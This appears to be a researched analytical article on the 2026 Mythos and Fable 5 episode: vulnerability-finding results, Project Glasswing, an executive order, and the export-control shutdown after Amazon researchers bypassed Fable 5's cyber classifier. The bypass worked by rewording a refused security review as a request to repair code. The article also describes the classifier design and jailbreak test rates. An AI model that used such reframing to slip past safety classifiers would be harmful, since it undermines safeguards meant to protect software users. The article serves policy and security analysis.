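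To look for unreported flaws, the team put each program in an isolated environment and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that amounted to a request to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain one, and separate copies of it then searched them. A final copy reviewed the reports and threw out the trivial ones. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

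Some findings were less dangerous than they sounded. FFmpeg, a widely used video program, had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The team thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Mythos Preview also failed to write an exploit for a flaw in software that keeps a cloud service's customers separate from each other. In Linux, however, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

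Maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws by then, so Anthropic couldn't describe most of them without helping attackers. Instead, it published cryptographic hashes of some of the reports. A hash reveals nothing about a document, but once the document is published, anyone can check that the two match. The hashes can prove that Anthropic had those reports in April, but they don't show whether the reports were correct.

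Two academic benchmarks have since provided stronger evidence for the comparison. ExploitBench, described by Cheng and colleagues, uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It gives each model the vulnerable code and the patch, then scores how far the model gets from triggering the flaw towards running arbitrary code. All the models could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code on 21 of the 41. No other model did so on any flaw with the same tools, though one did on two flaws with its own private tooling. On this evidence, the ability to produce a proof of concept that triggers a flaw did very little to distinguish the most dangerous model from the rest.

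ExploitGym covers 898 repaired flaws in a wider range of software and allows two hours for each. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Some of the software's usual protections were switched off in those runs, so the results probably overstate what either model could do to a well-defended target. Anthropic ran the Claude models on both benchmarks itself, but it gave the ExploitBench transcripts to that benchmark's team, who verified them.

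UK AISI tested models on its cyber ranges, which simulate multi-stage attacks. By late May it had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both ranges from start to finish, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026). The ranges test more of an attack than any benchmark of single exploits, because an attacker who has broken into one machine still has to reach the others. How well the result applies to a real company depends on how difficult the simulated attack is, since real networks may have staff and software trying to stop the intruder.

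David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, questioned the alarm, saying it was "hard to ignore that Anthropic has a history of scare tactics." Anthropic has a commercial interest in its model looking formidable, but the benchmark developers, UK AISI and the software makers who repaired the flaws had no obvious stake in that.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a plan to release Mythos Preview only to defenders instead of putting it on general sale. Eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Amazon Web Services, got access, as did more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It was also discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.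 Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before other companies had equally capable models, which it later expected to happen within 6 to 12 months.

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had counted more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity that the partners had found in their own software. Anthropic did not publish how many of those flaws outsiders had confirmed. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities that it found in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

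Mythos Preview reported 23,019 flaws in more than a thousand open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Independent security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found 1,587 to be real and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical. From this sample, Anthropic estimated that the 6,202 reports included nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. The estimate holds only if the unchecked reports are as likely as the checked ones to be serious flaws, but in April Carlini and colleagues had described sending the most severe findings to reviewers first.

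Reviewers also agreed less with the model's severity ratings in the larger sample. In April, they had agreed exactly with the model on 89% of 198 reports. By May, only 69% of the confirmed flaws that the model had rated high or critical were still rated that way after review. The samples aren't strictly comparable, but the model's own counts are likely to shrink under review. Even so, reviewers confirmed more than a thousand serious flaws in widely used software, which is a very large number.

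Repairs came far more slowly. Maintainers had patched 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Most were still within the usual 90-day disclosure window, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers, already swamped by poor AI-written bug reports, asked Anthropic to slow down. Until maintainers catch up, an attacker with a similar model could also discover each new flaw independently.

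On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was expanding Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which Anthropic and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop". Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week later.

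### The executive order of 2 June

On the day of that announcement, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It differed little from a draft that Politico had published on 22 May (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026). Before that draft, some officials had publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The US Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. The order gave no agency that kind of power over AI models.

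Instead, officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer could ask the government whether a model under development was a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. (Hindustan Times describes this as access 30 days before public release, but the text counts from the release to partners, which may come much earlier.)

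The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials and using a classified set of tests. Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not be able to predict whether its model will be covered. The threshold concerns a model's cyber capabilities, but the order does not specify whether the agency should test with the safeguards on or off. That choice could determine whether Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, are treated the same way.

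The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Cyber Director. Companies would take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse would check that reported software vulnerabilities are real, set priorities for fixing them and distributing the patches, and coordinate the search for vulnerabilities so that participants don't duplicate work. It might relieve backlogs like Glasswing's. But its task covers flaws in software, and the order names no office to receive reports that someone has bypassed a model's safeguards.

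Another section directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under laws including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The section makes no exception for good-faith research, so researchers still had to rely on the Justice Department's 2022 policy.

The clearinghouse was due by 2 July and the voluntary framework by 1 August. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or other government approval before a model's release. This limit applies only to that section. A later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, which included the Commerce Department's power over exports.

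## June 2026: the Amazon report and the order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. By that Friday night, Amazon researchers had found a way round one of its safeguards, Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury Secretary about it, and a Commerce Department order had led Anthropic to switch the model off worldwide.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

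Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) but different safeguards. Organisations in Project Glasswing that already had Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5, which came without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates Mythos 5's hacking skills far above those of Claude Opus 4.8, until then the company's most capable model on general sale, but only modestly above those of Mythos Preview.

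Anthropic modelled Fable 5's cyber filter on its constitutional classifiers, with a probe that screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second model. Anthropic trained this second model on harmful exchanges and on attacks that its own automated testers generated. It gave most weight to long, multi-step tasks that an AI model carries out by itself, because those make widespread abuse possible. A request to repair one file is very different from these tasks, so the training presumably covered it less well.

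On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead, and the user gets a notice. Someone who asks Fable 5 to break into a print server therefore gets whatever help Opus 4.8 would give. The classifiers fired consistently across Anthropic's cyber tests, so Fable 5 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave attackers no more help than the older model. But nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests, so the conclusion holds only for requests that the classifiers catch.

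Anthropic reported in its launch post that Fable 5's safeguards, which also cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before release. It also began keeping all traffic, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days to investigate new jailbreaks.

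The July account of the classifiers, in which Anthropic set out its four categories of request, gives many more examples:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Wiping a victim's files; sabotaging a water plant; setting up hidden channels to control hacked machines | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Stealing passwords; breaking out of a virtual machine; testing payment systems; finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
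| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Analysing logs; installing patches; moving code to a more secure language | Allow, though the safety margin still catches some |

Some of the boundaries separate similar tasks, such as taking malware apart to see how it works, which is benign, and debugging it, which is prohibited. Anthropic made the safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a block is weak evidence that the company considered the request dangerous. The table describes how Anthropic wanted the classifiers to behave in July, after it learned of the Amazon finding, and may not exactly match the boundaries it had set on 9 June.

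### Testing before the release

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, though UK AISI made progress towards one in what the launch post calls a brief initial testing window.

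An outside bug bounty accounted for about 1,000 of those hours. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked only for a specific task. That averages one attempt every 36 seconds, so they presumably automated much of the work.

Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short hacking task, and could restart or rewind the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

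One outside partner sent single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner used one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

These are good results, but they mostly measure resistance to people who ask for something plainly harmful. Most of these tests would probably not have counted a programmer's request to repair a file as an attack, even if the answer revealed the file's flaws. Anthropic had also warned on launch day that probably nobody could rule out universal jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them at scale.

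### What Amazon's researchers did

The Amazon paper is not public. Anthropic has reviewed it, and Amazon shared it with US officials. Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked for an opinion, wrote in June that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Atlantic calls the document the White House's report, but the details match the Amazon study. Most of what outsiders know about the study comes from Moussouris and Anthropic, who both opposed the order. In June, Amazon would not confirm that it had tested the model for jailbreaks.

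The researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, according to Moussouris's Luta Security post, which does not specify the versions of the last two. They used open-source code with flaws already in the CVE catalogue, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Comparing the three models could have shown how much Fable 5's safeguards blocked and how much of the same work a weaker model could do, but Moussouris does not report how the models' answers differed.

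Fable 5 refused the security review but produced patches when the researchers asked it to repair the code. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that the model had to find the flaws to repair them, so an attacker could use the same request to locate them.

The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the patches. Moussouris said in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) that these scripts "could be turned into proof of concept code". She added that the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code.

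Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, described a demonstration that identified a small number of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention exploit code. On 30 June, Anthropic disclosed that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. That code may have been one of the test scripts. It is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it only crashed a program or took control of it.

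Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. It also sold access to Fable 5 through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, alongside its own competing Nova models. As a Glasswing partner, it had access to Mythos for defensive work.

A company that hosts a model for its customers has an ordinary reason to test it. Amy Herzog, Amazon's cloud security chief, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the company's AI Red Team had worked with Anthropic to improve Fable's protections. Kahn still found it unclear why Amazon had run the June tests. Amazon's commercial interests do not settle the question, because the shutdown removed a competitor to Nova but also removed a product that Amazon sold and hurt a company that it partly owned.

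### Tuesday to Thursday

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times that Fable 5 was coming and had heard no objection.

The Washington Post, however, reported that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before the release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays that report and describes a dispute over who had access to Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request. Other reports named SK Telecom,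 which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

The administration had also fallen out with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the government responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". David Sacks, the White House adviser, rejected suggestions that this dispute had led to the order.

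On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials about another subject. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he mentioned the jailbreak on the call, and that the officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He described the jailbreak but stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models.

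Axios reports that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share the study. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and on Friday morning. Axios does not name them or describe any findings of their own. If they had found other bypasses, the government had more evidence than the Amazon paper, but Anthropic believed on Friday that officials had received only one potential jailbreak.

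The accounts conflict on whether Amazon volunteered the finding. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. In Herrera and Nolan's account, Jassy brought up the finding by chance. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks. Both versions could be true if officials had asked Amazon's security staff for a view and Jassy then raised the finding on an unrelated call.

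It is also uncertain which part of the government heard first. Herrera and Nolan write that the White House heard before the Treasury, while the Washington Examiner, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a meeting between Jassy and several officials, including Bessent. Neither account mentions an early call to the Commerce Department, although Commerce runs the export controls and houses CAISI.

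The date Anthropic received the report is the least certain. Kahn wrote that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted the company, while Herrera and Nolan wrote three days later that Amazon had "promptly notified" it. Moussouris's post implies that she had the paper before the order. Kahn also relays a suggestion from a source quoted by Axios that consulting her had helped to bring about the order, because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". This evidence suggests that Anthropic probably had the paper by Friday afternoon. It is not known whether Anthropic had it before Jassy spoke to Bessent, so it is hard to judge how closely Amazon followed coordinated disclosure.

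### Friday, 12 June

One official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a longer Wall Street Journal estimate of nearly 24 hours. If they spent that long before the order, they would have started at about 5:30 p.m. on Thursday, which is hard to reconcile with calls from Amazon on Thursday night.

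An Anthropic source gave a different account of the day, saying the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Herrera and Nolan cite another account from the company's side, that the government had not previously indicated any such concern.

Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic could hardly have made a proper repair in 90 minutes. The classifier it trained against the technique was ready by the end of the month. But Anthropic could have paused access while it worked, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that fixing the problem or pausing access would have avoided the order. Amodei argued in several calls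 that the bypass was narrow. Politico reported that Bessent told him during one of those calls that he was making a bad decision.

The deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. and the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., by Anthropic's account. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown on Anthropic's* instead places the 90 minutes after the letter, which would put the deadline at about 6:50 p.m. Axios puts the ultimatum before the letter, as do Herrera and Nolan, and the Anthropic source's 1 p.m. call fits that order. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

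Nolan relays a Semafor report that gives another possible reason for the hurry. Unnamed sources said the government suspected that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak Amazon had found, but Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

### What the order required

Export controls are usually published rules that apply to everyone who sells a listed item. The Commerce Department can also inform a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the one to Amodei, and Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic needed an individually validated licence to share either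 model with any foreign national anywhere. Herrera and Nolan add that Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence by notifying a company directly. According to The Executive Brief's *Trump export control order forced Anthropic to disband Mythos derivative Fable 5*, the letter cited an "unacceptable risk" of use by or for military intelligence. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

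US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even if that person is in the United States (a "deemed export"). A German programmer in Seattle who asked Fable 5 to repair the print server's code would therefore count as a foreign recipient, and so would a Canadian engineer at Anthropic. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because Anthropic could not reliably check the nationality of the remaining users. The order took effect immediately, leaving no time to build such a check, so the company disabled both models for everyone.

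Anthropic describes the restriction as applying to foreign nationals, but Herrera and Nolan write that it also covered any user abroad, so Americans abroad may have needed a licence too. Citizens of allied countries got no exemption. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation told Reuters that even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic could no longer do research and development on the models (Arab News, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, 2026).

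The letter also covered Mythos 5, which was available only to selected partners and had no cyber safeguards to jailbreak. The Amazon finding alone does not explain that restriction. The underlying model's capability or the dispute over which foreign organisations had access might also have contributed. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos, and that any future model at its level would have to go through the administration. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an executive order that relied on voluntary cooperation.

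It is uncertain whether export law allows such an order. A user in Berlin who prompts Fable 5 receives text, while the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. Whether the provider has exported anything is unsettled, according to the Harvard Law Review. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export law because it applied to people who only used a model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He said Congress and regulators had not designed these powers for publicly accessible AI systems. The order could also face a First Amendment challenge, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

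In *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), sent on 18 June and published by Rep. Liccardo's office, members of the House of Representatives asked what criteria the department would use to grant a licence, how long that would take and who could restore access. They also asked whether any wider control would go through public comment and review by other agencies, which they said the 2018 act required. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). The two positions may be compatible, because the members asked about a general rule and Kessler was defending a letter to one company. But such a letter lets the department act before other agencies have checked its reading of the evidence.

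Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks ended two days later with the controls still in place. The government first relaxed the controls on 26 June, for Mythos 5 only. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second Lutnick letter, which dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on general sale the next day with the new classifier.

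## June 2026: what the Amazon report did and did not show

The two sides largely agreed that Fable 5 had refused to review some code for security, then repaired it when Amazon's researchers reworded the request. Officials concluded that a safeguard on an exceptionally capable model had failed. Anthropic and many security specialists focused instead on the output, which was a set of repairs and test scripts that weaker models could also produce.

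### The government's case

The public version of the government's case comes mostly from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, who posted his account on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises it. Sacks wrote that the jailbreak bypassed the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted hacking skills of Mythos. He said Anthropic had itself lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so a bypass that let people operate it must be serious.

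This argument is stronger than it may sound because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, so only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the skills of Mythos 5. A week before the release, Anthropic itself had said that safeguards of the necessary strength had not yet been developed. Within two days of the release, Amazon's researchers got past one of Fable 5's safeguards, which is a problem even if they obtained nothing dangerous.

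Officials also had an answer to the objection that other models could do the same work. One told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set, presumably meaning that someone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have Mythos 5, a more capable model than GPT-5.5 without its safeguards. Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench had shown this gap in capability.

One output in Amazon's study was code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic did not disclose this until 30 June, but Amazon had shared the study with officials before the order, so they presumably knew about the code while Anthropic was publicly describing a few minor, known flaws. A White House official told Politico, in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof", but did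 not say of what. The agency may have confirmed only that the bypass worked, or it may have reached the much stronger conclusion that the bypass gave access to dangerous capabilities.

Officials also reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Anthropic had planned to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find. This one began with a three-word request that any programmer might type by accident, although turning the answer into scripts took further manual work.

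Over three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, according to Politico. White House officials had heard him compare the dangers of Anthropic's technology to a nuclear bomb, and they could not understand why he would leave the model running with a known flaw in its safeguards. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* quotes his 2023 warning that "a jailbreak could be life or death". A senior official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging.

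A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged, or even asked, the company to work with the government, and that officials had simply set a 90-minute deadline. In its statement that evening, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Both sides had reason to slant their accounts. Even by its own account, Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was the basis of the order, and it could have switched Fable 5 off for a day or two at some commercial cost. The refusal is evidence about Anthropic's judgement but reveals very little about what the bypass could do.

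Officials also accused Anthropic of releasing Fable 5 without waiting for the clearinghouse that the president had ordered on 2 June, and of knowing that a jailbreak could occur. This complaint is weaker, because the clearinghouse was meant to handle software flaws, and the order's separate framework for testing models was voluntary and not due until August. Anthropic had also said publicly on launch day that jailbreaks were likely.

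### The suspected Chinese access

In Semafor's original article, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites one person familiar with the matter, who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The article does not connect this access with Amazon's method, although Nolan's summary of Semafor's reporting says the group used the jailbreak that Amazon found. Albergotti could not establish how the White House had learned of the access, which organisation was involved or how it had got in. One fear was distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of a better one.

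Anthropic prohibits the use of its products from within China. It said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks, which leaves open whether the access happened. The suspicion was plausible because unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos in April using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware.

If the suspicion was right, it would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards to bypass. It would not strengthen the case against Fable 5, because a group that can already use Mythos does not need to bypass Fable's safeguards.

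### Moussouris's reading and the open letter

Katie Moussouris wrote in the Luta Security post that repairing a file, explaining why and testing the repair are everyday defensive work, and that asking a model for such help is not a guardrail bypass. In a passage that Willison quotes, she told The Atlantic that what the researchers saw was "the model working as intended".

Her account deserves considerable weight because she had read the paper and has decades of standing in vulnerability reporting, including a seat on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. But Anthropic chose her as a reader, and she had spent years fighting broad export controls on security work. Without the paper, outsiders cannot check whether another specialist would have described it the same way. She lists the outputs as patches and scripts to test them, then adds, "That's it." Anthropic later disclosed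 the exploit demonstration. The two descriptions may refer to the same file, since a script that tests a repair has to trigger the flaw, but a Treasury Secretary would understand "exploit" very differently from "test script".

Whether the technique was a bypass depends partly on how the term is defined. Fable 5 had refused the security review, so the technique got the model to do something Anthropic had designed the safeguards to stop. Anthropic conceded this on 30 June, when it called the behaviour a borderline case and wrote that the technique had reached a task the safeguards block only as a precaution. Moussouris is in effect objecting that the safeguards should never have covered that task.

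A wider group of specialists protested over the same weekend. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, dated Sunday, 14 June. The number of signatures depends on when journalists looked:

- Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 on Sunday evening.
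- Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026) gives 30-plus and dates the letter to Monday, so it probably used an older count.
- SC Media and The Decoder had more than 100 by about 16 June.
- PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports more than 120.

The signatories included executives and researchers from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia. They argued that the jailbreak had only enabled secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive capability, and that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the same work. The order did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which offered similar help with finding and patching flaws. Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, so in their view the controls took tools away from defenders while barely slowing attackers.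 They asked the government to lift the order and commit to a new process for assessing AI risk.

Moussouris, one of more than a hundred signatories, wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the paper, so the number of signatures does not show how many people had examined the evidence. The signatories could still judge whether the behaviour described in the press was ordinary, and they were about as well qualified as anyone to do so.

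The letter is less convincing on Mythos itself. It describes Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", which is hard to reconcile with the ExploitBench results or with Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model. The letter's case against the order doesn't depend on Mythos being unexceptional, since the Amazon finding could be trivial either way.

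Stamos was more precise when he spoke to Axios. He said the White House seemed to have been alarmed that Fable 5 could create a proof of concept. A proof of concept can give an intruder a blueprint, but it also helps a security team understand what to protect. Only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could then build a fully autonomous attack. He added that Fable could not take the whole Linux kernel and find all its security bugs, and that Amazon was not claiming it could.

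Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, his distinction holds only as long as Fable's other safeguards do. Anthropic's pre-release tests suggest that those safeguards mostly held. But these are the developer's own figures, and an official who had just learned of a bypass the tests had missed might well have discounted them.

### Anthropic's replication

The most useful evidence came from giving the same work to other models. On 12 June, Anthropic wrote that publicly available models, including GPT-5.5, could find the flaws in Amazon's report without any bypass. After more than two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others, Anthropic gave fuller results:

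| Task in the Amazon report | Less capable models that could also do it |
|---|---|
| Identify the vulnerabilities | "Many", including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |
| Show how to exploit the single vulnerability | All that Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7 |

Haiku is one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, so its presence suggests that the exploit demonstration was easy. Anyone can download Kimi and run it on their own machine, where no developer can monitor their use or cut off their access. An attacker interested in the flaws that Amazon used would therefore gain essentially nothing from Fable 5.

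Anthropic was not a neutral tester, because its best model was off the market and it had a government to persuade. In its post, it did not report the prompts, the number of attempts or any false alarms. It also did not specify how much code the models had to search, or whether they had to locate the flaw before writing the demonstration. Reading one short file is far easier than searching a large project. For the first task, Anthropic's claim covers only "many" models, not all of them.

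The result is still believable. The flaws were known or planted, so they were probably easy to spot. The weaker models could also trigger every flaw on ExploitBench. Amazon and the government had the paper and could repeat the tests, so a false claim would have been a foolish risk for a company negotiating with both.

A Hindustan Times article points the same way but is weaker evidence. It reports that independent security researchers analysed the Amazon report and determined that Amazon had neither fully jailbroken the model nor used it to write the code needed for a cyberattack. The article does not name the researchers, and Moussouris had believed shortly before that she was the only outside reader. The exploit demonstration that Anthropic disclosed later involved one known flaw and fell well short of an attack, but it is a reason to treat the finding about code with care.

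Anthropic also wrote that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This would be striking because the Commerce Department issued the order, but the public has only Anthropic's account of the assessment. The assessment was also of the safeguards as a whole, so CAISI could have held this view and still thought that the Amazon bypass needed urgent repair.

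### How far the result should have moved an official

Bayes' rule can help check the inference from "someone got past a safeguard" to "the model's exceptional skills are exposed". Under this rule, a result supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The hypothesis here is that the bypass exposes exceptional skills, meaning that someone who uses it can get hacking work from Fable 5 that no other available model would do. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of the real risk.

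Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a bypass unlocks exceptional skill. Out of 1,000 bypasses with that same chance, 100 would unlock it and 900 would not. Fable 5 then repairs some fairly easy flaws in a test. Easy repairs need no special skill, so this result would occur with 95% of the bypasses that unlock exceptional skill and 90% of those that don't. That makes 95 bypasses of the first kind and 810 of the second. The chance that the bypass unlocks exceptional skill is now 95 out of 905, or about 10.5%, which is barely higher than the official's first estimate.

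Suppose the researchers had used the bypass to find a flaw that no other model could find. A dangerous bypass might produce this result only 50% of the time, since a few attempts can easily miss. A harmless one might appear to produce it 2% of the time, for instance because the testers did not try hard enough with the other models. That leaves 50 dangerous bypasses and 18 harmless ones, so the probability that the bypass is dangerous rises to about 74%.

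| Invented result | Chance if the bypass opens exceptional skill | Chance if it does not | Probability afterwards, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws repaired | 95% | 90% | 10.5% | 51% |
| Flaw found that no other model can find | 50% | 2% | 74% | 96% |

The last column shows an official who was already alarmed, perhaps because of secret intelligence or distrust of Anthropic. The easy repairs barely change that official's level of concern either. If officials ended up very worried, something other than the repairs must have caused most of the worry.

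The 90% figure is the most open to dispute. An official could argue that three ordinary words should have been unlikely to get past Fable 5's safeguards if they were sound, and put the chance at, say, 30%. The same calculation then gives 26%, a rise that nobody should ignore. Anthropic replies that the leak was in the safety margin and so reveals little about the core. The argument therefore depends on how closely failures in the margin correlate with failures at the core, which the Amazon test did not measure.

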